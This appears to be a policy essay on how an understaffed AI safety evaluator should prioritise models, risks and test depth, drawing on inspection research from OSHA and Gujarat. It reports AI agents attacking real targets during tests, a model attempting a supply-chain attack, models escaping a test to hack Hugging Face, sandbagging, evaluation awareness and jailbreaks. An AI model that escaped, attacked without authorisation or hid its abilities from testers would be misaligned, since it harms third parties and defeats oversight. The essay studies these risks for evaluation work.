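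The best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones, so tests of closed models give some warning of what open-weight models may soon be able to do. In July 2026 AISI estimated the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. On AISI's attack simulation The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. For open-weight models released from January to September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

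The estimate is rough. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that was not at the frontier in hacking. But AISI did no special elicitation for the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It also cautioned that it could not predict from these results how soon open models would match the large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April.

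Later results suggest that they may catch up within the same range. Fasano and colleagues published their findings on GLM-5.3 five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in July, three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it succeeded in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. It also never ran code of its own choosing on the target in 41 exploit-building tasks, while the best models did so in about 20. The lag is therefore shorter for a first success than for reliable success, and an attacker who can easily retry may need to succeed only once.

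With a lag of four to seven months between closed and open models, an evaluator that tests closed models first and finishes on release day can expect to give defenders at most that much warning. If testing takes two months longer, defenders have two to five months to prepare. Testing before deployment gives them more time. The evaluator can also use the lag to prepare its tasks, so that it can check each new open model within days.

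These checks can be fairly cheap. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on a cyber range cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 for the two Opus models. Once the weights are public, the evaluator does not need the developer's permission. It can also spend less on testing safeguards, since people who run the model themselves can often remove its refusals.

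This approach has two limits. AISI measured the lag only for hacking, so an evaluator can't assume it would get as much warning for biological weapons. Several organisations may also pick the same obvious model. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own assessment of GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code on 30 October, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). By then, CAISI, Anthropic and Irregular had reported on the model's hacking ability. Another small institute would probably have learned more by testing the model's biological knowledge.

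### Why the American center tests Chinese models

By contrast, the CAISI assessments that NIST lists all cover models from Chinese companies, and most of these models were behind the American frontier when CAISI tested them. The list covers several early DeepSeek models, then DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

This makes sense given the center's mandate. It must test for dangerous abilities and also assess the state of international competition, the adoption of foreign systems, and possible backdoors or foreign influence in those systems, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The first DeepSeek evaluation covered 19 benchmarks and compared the models' cost-effectiveness with that of American models, according to Longterm Wiki's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The GLM-5.2 report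 includes mathematics scores and Z.ai's market value, which have little to do with whether the model can help an attacker.

CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the frontier by about eight months across five fields. An evaluator that cared only about new dangers might have put such a model near the bottom of its list. But the eight-month gap is the main result for officials who want to know how far ahead American companies are. A weaker model could also be worth testing for security if many American businesses used it, because a backdoor would expose them all.

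The two purposes overlap for models like GLM-5.3, which was both a leading Chinese product and a new source of risk. When they don't overlap, broad comparisons take staff time that the center could spend on more dangerous models. It is hard to tell how much time, because the center also tests American models and the published list probably understates their share. The administration banned publishing assessments in June, evidently with exceptions for the later reports on Chinese models.

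### When to test a model again

A model can become more dangerous after its first test. AISI's 2024 list of reasons to test again includes new tools (such as web search), fine-tuning (extra training) on material from a particular field, and a longer context window, which lets the model take in more text at once. Advances elsewhere also count, such as when someone publishes a better agent framework or a new way around safeguards. Wider access, changed safeguards and incidents are also reasons to test again.

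An evaluator can save effort by repeating only the tests that a change affects.

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New tools or a longer context window | Agent tasks that use the new feature |
| Fine-tuning, or letting customers do it | Ability in the relevant field, and whether refusals survive |
| Wider access | Safeguards, if the first test assumed trusted users |
| Changed safeguards | Safeguards only |
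| A new attack method or agent framework | A sample of the strongest models already in use |
| An incident | The behaviour involved, in that model and its rivals |

Even so, if fifteen models each had four such changes a year, the evaluator would face 60 retests. These would take one tester 120 working days at two days each, or 600 working days, nearly three years, at ten days each. Without legal powers, the evaluator also depends on developers to report changes that are not public.

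Incidents deserve priority because they show what a model has done outside the conditions its testers planned for. During a routine cyber test in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software or services the target relies on. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made similar unauthorised attacks in simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. An incident with one company's model can therefore be a good reason to test another company's.

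### Models used only inside a company

AISI's accessibility proxy gives low priority to a model that only a company's own staff can use. This is reasonable if the worry is misuse by the public, but the model could still act against its developer's wishes or help build its successors with little supervision. OpenAI models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, so a model can harm outsiders without being released.

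Most of the other filters also work badly here, because an evaluator can't score a model it has never heard of. Developer size still works, since the evaluator can regularly ask every large developer what its strongest internal model can do and what the company uses it for.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the public can't see what happens inside AI companies. The company proposes to report how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides up its computing power. It also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

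METR tried something similar when it examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was allowed to disclose that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it.

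A government evaluator that can handle secrets might persuade a company to show it more by agreeing to publish less. It would still need experienced people to interpret what it saw, since much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible explanations. A small evaluator could do only a few such reviews a year, so it should probably start with companies that report a large jump in their internal models' abilities or that give their models the most freedom to do research.

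## Choosing which risks to test and how deeply

After choosing a model, an evaluator has to decide what to test it for. Hacking, biological and chemical weapons, escape from human control and harm to the public each need different tests and experts. In October 2024 AISI said it chose among them by focusing on risks with the greatest potential for harm, areas where government has special expertise, and work that others were not already doing.

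These reasons leave out whether a result would change anyone's decision and whether a valid test exists. Unless it considers both, an evaluator could pick a very serious risk and still spend months on a test that measures the wrong thing or that ministers ignore.

### Grounds for ranking a risk

Severity is the amount of harm a risk could cause, and plausibility is how likely a model is to contribute to that harm soon. Both are hard to estimate for frontier models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) attributes a lack of stable scientific consensus to rapid technological change. It also describes the methods for anticipating misuse as immature, particularly because a model's abilities depend on the tools and software that people connect to it.

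Safeguard tests show why it matters whether a result would change a decision. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found a universal jailbreak, an attack that works for many different harmful requests, in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* mentions a competition that found over 60,000 successful attacks on 19 commercial systems. Another test of whether experts can break a model's safeguards would almost certainly show that they can, and nobody would act on the result. Measuring how long the attack takes is more informative. On two models released six months apart, AISI's experts needed 10 minutes for one and more than seven hours for the other. A developer could reasonably release the model that took longer to break more widely.

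AISI also wants to define in advance which results would count as crossing a danger threshold. This should make it harder for officials or companies to explain away an awkward result.

Government evaluators have an advantage over AI companies in testing risks whose details are secret. AISI says that working out how an attack would unfold often requires highly sensitive information about methods and the people who might use them. An AI company can hire biologists, but it usually can't read intelligence reports on which groups are looking for which pathogens.

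The last ground, validity, is the hardest to satisfy. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) set out what must be true before a model's failure on a test counts as evidence of safety. The testers must have considered every relevant route to harm and drawn out the model's full ability, and the test task must be something the model has to be able to do to cause the harm. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators may be able to justify these assumptions for misuse, since evaluators only have to match what human attackers could think of. They see no way at present to justify them for AI systems acting on their own, because a model might find a route that no human has considered.

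### How four kinds of risk compare

Applied to the main risks, these grounds give roughly the following ratings. They are judgements, and new evidence could change them.

| Risk | Severity | Plausibility | Would a result change a decision? | Government's special knowledge | Valid test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | High | Already happening | Often | High | Good |
| Biological and chemical misuse | Very high | Uncertain | Yes, if it showed real help to novices | High | Partial |
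| Loss of control | Possibly the highest | Rising | Yes, but few tests are convincing | Low | Weak |
| Societal harms | Moderate but widespread | Already happening | Rarely before release | Low | Good but slow |

Cyber misuse probably deserves the most testing, because a program can check whether an attack worked, intelligence agencies know a lot about real attackers, and the hacking skills of Mythos Preview have already led to international warnings. Models have also become better at hacking very quickly. In late 2023, they completed fewer than 9% of AISI's apprentice-level hacking tasks, and by late 2025 the best models completed half. A year later, GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's hardest simulated network in every run.

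The strongest models now solve that network, so evaluators should move some of this effort to safeguards and open-weight models, where results are harder to predict.

Biological and chemical misuse comes second, and cheap tests for it are nearly past their usefulness. The AI Security Institute found that the best models scored up to 60% higher than people with PhDs on its open-ended biology questions. In another of its studies, non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with those who had only the internet. But in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, access to models made no significant difference.

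These findings are compatible, because writing a good protocol is different from carrying it out, and the trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Another set of questions can't settle the matter, because models are already known to do well on them. An evaluator should therefore run fewer but deeper tests for biology than for hacking, and should regularly check how long it takes to break the safeguards.

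Loss of control might come first if evaluators ranked risks by severity alone, but it has the weakest tests. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) sorted the questions in several widely used benchmarks by the ability they test and found none on evading human oversight, self-replication or AI research. AISI has built tests of self-replication, in which a model tries to copy itself to other computers. On 11 of these tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The tasks were simplified, though, and models still struggled with the later stages, such as keeping access to the computers they had reached.

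In 2026, AI agents attacked real targets during tests, which makes loss of control more plausible than it looked a year earlier. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development. Ordinary pre-release tests can miss these risks, which depend on how a company uses and supervises its models internally. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the British think tank GovAI, recommends that independent evaluators have access similar to an employee's and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. A small evaluator would probably learn more from investigating incidents and examining a few companies' controls than from running a standard loss-of-control test on every model.

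Societal harms come last for testing before release, although they affect far more people. Many of the effects appear only after millions of people have used a product, and universities can study them on public models without secret information. In AISI's survey of 2,028 people in Britain, a third had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and 4% did so daily. AISI also found that larger models were more persuasive, but in another of its experiments, chatbots and internet searches had almost the same effect on people's political knowledge. The evaluator could fund some of the university research and keep a cheap test to catch any sudden jump in persuasiveness.

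### How narrow the focus should be

This ranking favours a narrow focus on national security, which AISI's 2025 name change also suggested. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) call technical staff the institute's most critical asset, warn against overstretching them, and want the institute to work where it can add unique value. A biologist with a security clearance is hard to replace, and cannot work on pathogens while studying lonely chatbot users. An evaluator with a narrow focus can also reuse its tests and its contacts in the intelligence agencies from one model to the next.

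One objection is that much of the harm from AI lies outside this remit. The World Internet Conference, an international body based in Beijing, divides the risks into five areas in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). It judges that three of them already cause considerable harm: misuse and crime, damage to the reliability of information, and failures in critical systems. Effects on jobs and education are building up more slowly. Catastrophic risks could have the worst consequences, but researchers know the least about what would trigger them.

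However, the World Internet Conference recommends different responses to these risks: quick containment for frequent harms, long-term monitoring for gradual ones, and dangerous-capability tests before deployment where the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. An evaluator could accept this scheme and still reserve its deep tests for weapons, major cyberattacks and loss of control.

A more worrying problem is that a narrow evaluator may stop noticing other dangers. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) cites the national planning scenarios used by FEMA, the US emergency management agency. Twelve of the 15 scenarios involved terrorism, which skewed the government's list of needed capabilities away from other threats. An institute staffed mainly by hackers and biologists could easily make the same mistake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that existing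 evaluations miss risks from using AI in new fields and for new tasks.

In practice, AISI's work has not become very narrow. In April 2026 it published research on reducing sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would also widen its remit in some ways, such as helping British testing companies become trusted providers, though they acknowledge that this would need a political decision. A sensible compromise for a smaller institute is to test a few risks deeply, run cheap screens for many others, and give a few people time to look for harms that nobody has a test for.

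### A priority index

An evaluator can combine most of these grounds into one number for each possible test:

Priority = (chance that the test reveals something decision-changing × loss then avoided) ÷ cost

The estimated chance that a test will prevent harm has to include the chance that someone acts on the result. If a test has a 20% chance of finding a serious danger, and officials would respond to half of such findings, the estimate should be 10%. The same test will therefore score lower for an evaluator with no legal powers than for a regulator. The estimate of the loss avoided should exclude any harm that another tester would have prevented.

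The figures below are invented, but they show how the index behaves.

| Test | Chance of changing a decision | Loss avoided | Cost | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack simulation on a new open-weight model | 15% | £100m | £50,000 | 300 |
| Biology uplift trial | 5% | £5bn | £1m | 250 |
| Loss-of-control test | 2% | £5bn | £500,000 | 200 |
| Persuasion study | 1% | £100m | £300,000 | 3 |

The order of the top three tests means very little. Halving the chance for the attack simulation moves it from first to third, and doubling the chance for the loss-of-control test moves it from third to first. The persuasion study's low rank is much more certain, because the evaluator would have to be wrong by a factor of about 60 for it to match the others. Evaluators can use the index to rule out tests that are clearly not worth the money, but not to choose between tests with similar scores.

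Cost is the only input an evaluator knows fairly well. It can estimate the chance that a test will change a decision partly from how often its past tests of the same kind did, but a young institute will have few cases to count. The loss avoided is a guess, and for a pandemic or a loss of control it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) used similar guesses to rank areas of AI security by cost-effectiveness. Fourteen people at a workshop scored the areas for importance, seven other experts judged how difficult each would be to work on, and the organisers combined the scores. Rankings like this depend on who does the scoring, so an evaluator should calculate each score with both pessimistic and optimistic inputs and see which conclusions hold under both.

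The evaluator also has to recalculate the index after each result. Once a trial shows that a model gives novices real help in a laboratory, a second trial of the same model is unlikely to change anything, however severe the risk.

### Tests for severe dangers and tests near the frontier

It would be a mistake to drop the tests that track gradual progress, though an evaluator that followed this index strictly might do so because few of them change a decision on their own. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show why these tests should be kept.

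Bova and colleagues place all dangers on a single scale, y, and assume that tests never give false alarms. Each AI model has a true level of danger, Y, but the testers see only the highest level at which one of their tests succeeded, which is therefore a lower bound on Y.

Test sensitivity, r(y), is the rate at which the tests detect danger around level y. It is high where the evaluator has many good tests and zero where it has none. Now suppose that a government worries about any model above a threshold, T. The evaluator misses such a model only if every test between T and Y fails to detect it. In a very thin slice of the scale, of width dy, the chance of missing it is about 1 − r(y)dy. Multiplying the chances for all the slices gives the probability of missing the model altogether, and subtracting that from one gives the probability of catching it:

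Probability of detection = 1 − exp(−∫ r(y) dy), with the integral running from T to Y

If sensitivity is k at every level, the evaluator catches a model d units past the threshold with probability 1 − exp(−kd). That is 63% when kd = 1, 86% when kd = 2 and 95% when kd = 3. A model that has only just crossed the threshold is very easy to miss. On average, the observed level of danger is about 1/k below the true level.

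The formula also implies diminishing returns from testing any one risk more deeply. Suppose an evaluator has the resources for kd = 2 on one risk, or kd = 1 on each of two equally serious risks. If it concentrates on one, it has an 86% chance of catching that danger and no chance of catching the other. If it splits its effort, it has a 63% chance of catching each, which is clearly better. This assumes that half the effort gives half the sensitivity, which is often untrue because some test infrastructure, such as a cyber range, is useless until it is complete.

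Bova and colleagues also used the model to show how gaps in testing affect the chance of missing a threshold crossing. They set the threshold at 5 on a scale from 0 to 10 and compared two evaluators, one four times as sensitive as the other. When testing covered the whole scale evenly, the weaker evaluator had just under a 10% chance of never noticing that a model had crossed the threshold. When sensitivity fell to 0.1 at levels above 6, that chance rose to 40%, compared with about 10% for the stronger evaluator. When they moved the threshold into the poorly tested part of the scale, both evaluators missed the crossing more than 80% of the time. Tests below the threshold can't make up for this, because they add nothing to the integral.

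One recommendation is to divide a fixed budget between tests for severe dangers and tests near the current frontier. An evaluator that tests only near the frontier will underestimate the danger more and more, because it bases each estimate of where the frontier is on earlier underestimates. If it tests only for a distant threshold, it won't see models approaching that threshold. It may then conclude that little is happening, cut its spending, and have no response ready when a model crosses the threshold.

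Evaluators have to start on severe tests early because these can take months to build. AISI's Zero Energy range took five months, and if AISI had waited for evidence that it needed a harder range, it would have had no adequate test for GPT-6 Astra. Bova and colleagues warn that an evaluator that starts late has to spend more, in less time, for even a moderate chance of catching the danger.

The model has serious limits. Real tests give false alarms, for instance when an AI system cheats. Hacking and biology don't fit on one scale, and a system that combines several moderate abilities may be more dangerous than one with a single strong ability. Barnett and Thiergart also question whether dangers arrive in a predictable order. If a system can gain a severe ability without first showing a milder one, tests near the frontier will give no warning.

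Nobody has measured r(y) for a real set of tests, either. Bova and colleagues could not work out the tests' sensitivity from evaluations published by two testing organisations, METR and Apollo Research. An evaluator can use the formula to think about where its coverage is thin, but it shouldn't tell a minister that it has an 86% chance of catching a dangerous model.

### Screening before deep testing

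In 2024 AISI described three levels of testing as an ideal it was working towards. It would start with quick automated tests in many areas. If these showed a relevant increase over earlier models, it would spend one to two weeks on more careful elicitation and some expert red-teaming. A large jump or a worrying finding at that stage would lead to several weeks of full red-teaming and possibly a human uplift study. The value of this system depends on how well the quick tests predict the results of the deeper ones, which AISI did not know.

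Suppose, for example, that an evaluator has 120 units of effort to test 12 models, two of which are dangerous. A deep test takes 20 units and catches a dangerous model 90% of the time. A screen takes 2 units.

Without screening, the evaluator can run deep tests on six randomly chosen models. On average, these include one of the two dangerous models, so the evaluator finds 0.9 dangerous models.

Alternatively, it can screen all 12 models for 24 units and then run deep tests on the three highest scorers and one of the other nine, chosen at random. Suppose the screen puts each dangerous model in the top three 80% of the time. The top three then include 1.6 dangerous models on average, and the random choice adds 0.04. The deep tests catch 90% of these.

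| | Six random deep tests | Screen, then four deep tests |
|---|---|---|
| Effort on screens | 0 | 24 |
| Effort on deep tests | 120 | 80 |
| Effort left over | 0 | 16 |
| Dangerous models given a deep test | 1.0 | 1.64 |
| Dangerous models found | 0.9 | 1.5 |

Screening finds about 60% more dangerous models and leaves 16 units unused. The gain is largest when dangerous models are rare. If six of the 12 models were dangerous, even a perfect screen would raise the number found only from 2.7 to 3.0, because the evaluator could run only four deep tests.

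The gain also depends on the quality of the screen. Let p be the chance that the screen puts a given dangerous model in the top three. On average, the evaluator then runs deep tests on 2p dangerous models from the top three and (2 − 2p)/9 from the rest, compared with one under random testing. The two approaches are equal when p is 7/16, or about 44%. Below that, the evaluator would find more dangerous models by skipping the screens. If the screen ranked models at random, p would be 25% and the evaluator would find only about 0.67 dangerous models on average.

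### How a screen could get that bad

A low token budget is one likely reason a screen would misrank models. It understates what models can do, especially newer ones, which make better use of long runs and are the ones the evaluator is looking for. If it lowered every score equally, the ranking would stay the same and the screen would still work.

Better elicitation can fix some of this without making the screen expensive. After working on its scaffold for two weeks, the AI Security Institute matched its earlier 25% success rate on a set of hacking tasks with about 13% of the tokens. A screen that covers only hacking could also miss a model with extensive knowledge of biological viruses.

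Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), some of them at AISI, gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and agent tasks and asked whether each came from a test (413 records) or ordinary use (333). The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. Given one record of each kind, it would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time. Among closed models, each company's newest scored higher than its predecessors.

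A model that recognises a test may not behave differently, and Li and colleagues did not measure whether models did. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) summarises some reassuring research. Sheshadri and colleagues compared how readily models comply when they believe their answers are being observed and when they don't, and found a compliance gap above 1% in only five of 25 models. Knecht and colleagues found that when models mention in their reasoning that they are being tested, this has a limited effect on what they do.

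Evaluators worry most about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly to hide an ability. Models can do this when researchers tell them to. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of its past tests for unprompted sandbagging and found no case of a model reasoning about underperforming. In a few cases, though, models noticed they were being tested and acted differently. The search also relied on what the models wrote, so it could have missed a model that didn't write down its reasoning. AISI has also tried detectors that look for deception in a model's internal activity. They worked well on small models but were less accurate on a larger one doing a complex task.

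About 45% of dangerous models would have to sandbag to ruin the screen in the example, bringing p down from 80% to 44%. This assumes that a dangerous model that sandbags in the screen never reaches the top three, that a deep test would still catch it 90% of the time, and that the screen works as before for the other models. Nothing in the published evidence comes close to that rate of sandbagging. But with a small token budget, p might start at 60%, and then only 27% would have to sandbag. If the same models also sandbagged successfully in the deep tests, neither screening nor random testing would catch them, but screening would still find about 60% more dangerous models than random testing.

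Awareness of being tested can also cause false alarms. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave badly because it realises that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. An evaluator might then use one of its few deep tests on a harmless model.

The problem is more serious for loss of control, because there the evaluator wants to know how a model behaves when it thinks nobody is checking. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator refused to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* cites evidence that models are more sensitive to safety tests than to capability tests. For now, evaluators can trust a screen for hacking skills more than one for good behaviour.

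The random deep test helps the evaluator check whether its screen works, which is also why some inspectorates make random visits. It finds only 0.04 dangerous models on average, so it would be hard to justify on other grounds. About 4% of the models outside the top three are dangerous if the screen is as good as assumed, and about 12% are if p has fallen to 44%. The evaluator can't tell these cases apart from one random test, so it has to keep records over many rounds and treat even one or two dangerous models among the random picks as a strong warning.

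### Keeping capacity in reserve

The example leaves 16 units unspent, about 13% of the budget. The evaluator could use them to spend 3.3 units on each screen instead of 2. For every ten percentage points this added to p, the evaluator would find another 0.16 dangerous models, four times as many as the random test finds.

But a small evaluator also needs spare capacity, because a strong open-weight model can appear without notice and an incident can make it urgent to retest an old model. Sixteen units is enough for eight more screens but not for one deep test. The simplest solution is to leave the random test until the end of the period. Until then, the evaluator has 36 units available, enough to screen a surprise model and give it a deep test. Cancelling the random test reduces detection very little in that round, but an evaluator that cancels it every time loses its check on the screen.

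An evaluator with money to spare may still be unable to run its tests. In August 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that its agents had taken action against real people during a cyber test, and it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how several teams then worked on tighter internet controls and live monitoring. AISI could resume most of its testing only around the start of October. During the same period, it lost early access to new American models for 17 days after the White House asked companies to hold them back, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

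More computing power would not have helped with either problem. An evaluator is better prepared if some of its staff can switch to another risk when one kind of testing stops, and if it has tests ready for open-weight models, which nobody can withhold once the weights are public.

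## What workplace and pollution inspectors have learned about targeting

There is little evidence on how well AI evaluators choose what to test, because they are so new. Workplace and pollution inspectors have been understaffed for much longer. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners oversee about 8 million workplaces and can visit fewer than 1% of them, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). Two studies, one of OSHA and one of a pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, used random inspections to measure how much an agency gains by choosing its targets well.

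### OSHA's inspection lottery

Comparing inspected workplaces with uninspected ones is a poor test of whether inspections work. Inspectors often go where there has been a recent accident or complaint, so the workplaces they visit already differ from the rest (*OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary*, 2014). Johnson, Levine and Toffel avoided this problem in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023) by studying a program in which OSHA chose some of its targets by lottery.

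The program, Site-Specific Targeting, ran from 1999 to 2014. For most of that time, OSHA collected injury figures each year from 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries. It put the roughly 3,500 with the highest injury rates on a primary list and about 7,000 more on a secondary list. Workplaces on the primary list averaged 12.8 injuries a year per 100 full-time workers, compared with 2.3 for all private workplaces. These figures count only injuries that led to time off, restricted work or a transfer.

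Each of OSHA's 81 local offices then estimated how many workplaces on its primary list it could inspect. If it could not inspect them all, software picked the targets at random. An office started on its secondary list only after it had finished the primary one.

The shortage of inspectors had therefore created an experiment, and Johnson and colleagues used the lists from 2001 to 2010 to compare the workplaces that the software selected with those it did not. Their sample has 16,141 entries, each for one workplace on one year's list. They estimate that an inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries (those that cause days off work) over five years, a reduction of 9%. They value the prevented injuries at about $125,000, roughly 35 times what the inspection cost OSHA.

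The study's funder, Arnold Ventures, was more cautious in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, which relies on the analysis the researchers had specified in advance. In that analysis, being picked for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3% over four years, a result just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.07). OSHA inspected only about 80% of the workplaces it picked, so the effect of an actual inspection would be a 4% reduction, or 0.8 injuries.

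That estimate is probably too low, because OSHA also inspected 24% of the other workplaces in later years, which made the two groups more alike. The 9% estimate adjusts for this. Workplaces just above the cut-off for a list also had about 7% fewer serious injuries the next year than those just below it, which suggests that the effect is real. Even if an inspection prevents only 0.8 serious injuries, it is worth about $43,000 at the study's value of $53,529 each, or 13 times its cost of $3,400.

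### What better targeting would have added

The lottery also allowed Johnson and colleagues to estimate how many injuries OSHA would have prevented by choosing workplaces differently. They trained two machine-learning models on a random half of the sample. One predicted how many injuries a workplace would have without an inspection, and the other predicted how many an inspection would prevent.

They then applied both models to the other half and identified the workplaces that each targeting rule would have chosen. The lottery had picked only some of the workplaces in each group, so the researchers could measure how much the group gained from inspections by comparing later injuries at workplaces that were picked with those at workplaces that weren't. They repeated this with 250 random splits, took the median result, and scaled it up to OSHA's full lists, assuming no additional inspections.

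| Rule for choosing workplaces | Injuries prevented, relative to OSHA's program |
|---|---|
| OSHA's program: high injury rate two years earlier, then a lottery | 1.0 |
| Most injuries over the previous four years | 1.9 |
| Most injuries predicted by machine learning | 2.1 |
| Largest benefit predicted by machine learning | 2.2 |

The four-year rule achieves three-quarters of the best rule's improvement without machine learning. Conversable Economist attributes this to injury rates jumping around from year to year. One bad accident can put a fairly safe factory on the list, but a factory with many injuries over four years more likely has a lasting problem. The study also seems to count total injuries rather than injuries per worker. If so, the rule favours large workplaces, where the same percentage improvement prevents more injuries.

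A simple rule is also easier to explain to the companies it selects. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) recommends machine learning but acknowledges concerns about the transparency and fairness of "black box" predictions.

Predicting the benefit of an inspection added little to predicting injuries. In a check on the lists from 2007 to 2010, being picked for inspection prevented 0.8 to 1.0 injuries a year at the workplaces with the most predicted injuries, and 0.6 to 0.7 at those with the largest predicted benefit. These estimates are too imprecise to show which rule is better, but OSHA could apparently have done well without predicting how each company would respond to an inspection.

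OSHA never tried the alternative rules, so these are estimates of what would have happened under them. They depend on injuries that companies reported themselves, and 15% of the sample had no injury data after the lottery. Neither problem seems to have distorted the results much. Data were missing about equally often for picked and unpicked workplaces, and the effect of being picked was slightly larger when the researchers excluded companies OSHA had cited for poor record-keeping.

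A more important limit is that every workplace in the lottery already had a high reported injury rate, so the study can't show how many dangerous workplaces never reached the lists. *OSHA's Site-Specific Targeting Program Has Limitations on Targeting and Inspecting High-Risk Worksites* (Department of Labor Office of Inspector General, 2012) found that the program excluded some of the highest-risk sites. *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* (Center for Progressive Reform) adds that targeting by injury rate sends inspectors to many firms that already comply with the rules, and misses firms that report inaccurately or have hazards that have not yet caused grave harm.

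OSHA's current rules partly address this problem. Under a May 2025 update, the agency can select workplaces with high or rising injury rates, but also those with rates "markedly below industry averages" and those that failed to submit their figures, according to Claims Journal (2025).

### Why extra inspections in Gujarat achieved little

OSHA's lottery covered only workplaces that looked dangerous. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, studied what happens when inspectors visit more plants regardless of how dangerous they look. They worked with Gujarat's environmental regulator, which was understaffed and inspected plants less often than the law required. The regulator roughly doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants, and it had to assign the extra visits at random.

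Pollution fell only slightly, and most of the drop came from plants that would have been just above the legal limit but ended up just below it. Most plants had the filters and other devices that the regulator required, and these reduced pollution sharply when plants used them, so the equipment was not the problem.

*More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, the researchers' own summary in Microeconomic Insights, attributes the weak result to the regulator reserving its penalties, which could include temporary closure, for the worst polluters. The extra inspections found many more plants at one or two times the legal limit, but no additional plants at five or ten times the limit, because the regulator already knew about those and visited them often. An average plant could expect no penalty even if inspectors came every day, so it had little reason to run its pollution-control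 equipment.

Duflo and colleagues then built a mathematical model in which the regulator has an imperfect signal of how much each plant pollutes and assigns its visits to reduce pollution as much as possible. They used the experiment's results to estimate how plants respond to inspections. They found that half of the plants got less than one discretionary visit a year, while those the regulator expected to pollute most might get ten. In simulations, inspections that the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

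This is good evidence against a fixed quota of visits for every plant, at least where inspectors know something useful about the plants and only extreme violations have consequences. But the threefold figure comes from a simulation in which the regulator is assumed to want to reduce pollution. A corrupt regulator could use the same freedom to leave favoured plants alone, and a minimum number of visits would make this harder.

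Duflo and colleagues compared inspectors' judgement with random choice, and Johnson and colleagues compared one formula with others, so neither study shows that judgement is better than a formula. The Gujarat regulator might have done even better with a simple rule based on several years of readings.

The regulator had poor information because inspectors had to judge a plant's pollution for a whole year from a couple of spot checks, each lasting about half an hour. Duflo and colleagues conclude that better monitoring, such as sensors that continuously send readings to the regulator, would reduce emissions. With better information, the regulator could also use milder penalties more often, which would give average plants a reason to comply.

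### Why agencies should keep some inspections random

If random inspections achieve a third as much as targeted ones, an agency that chooses one in ten of its inspections at random loses about 7% of its total effect. That is a fairly small loss for a check on its targeting rule. An agency that visits only the sites its rule selects never learns about the others, and its records will make the rule look better than it is.

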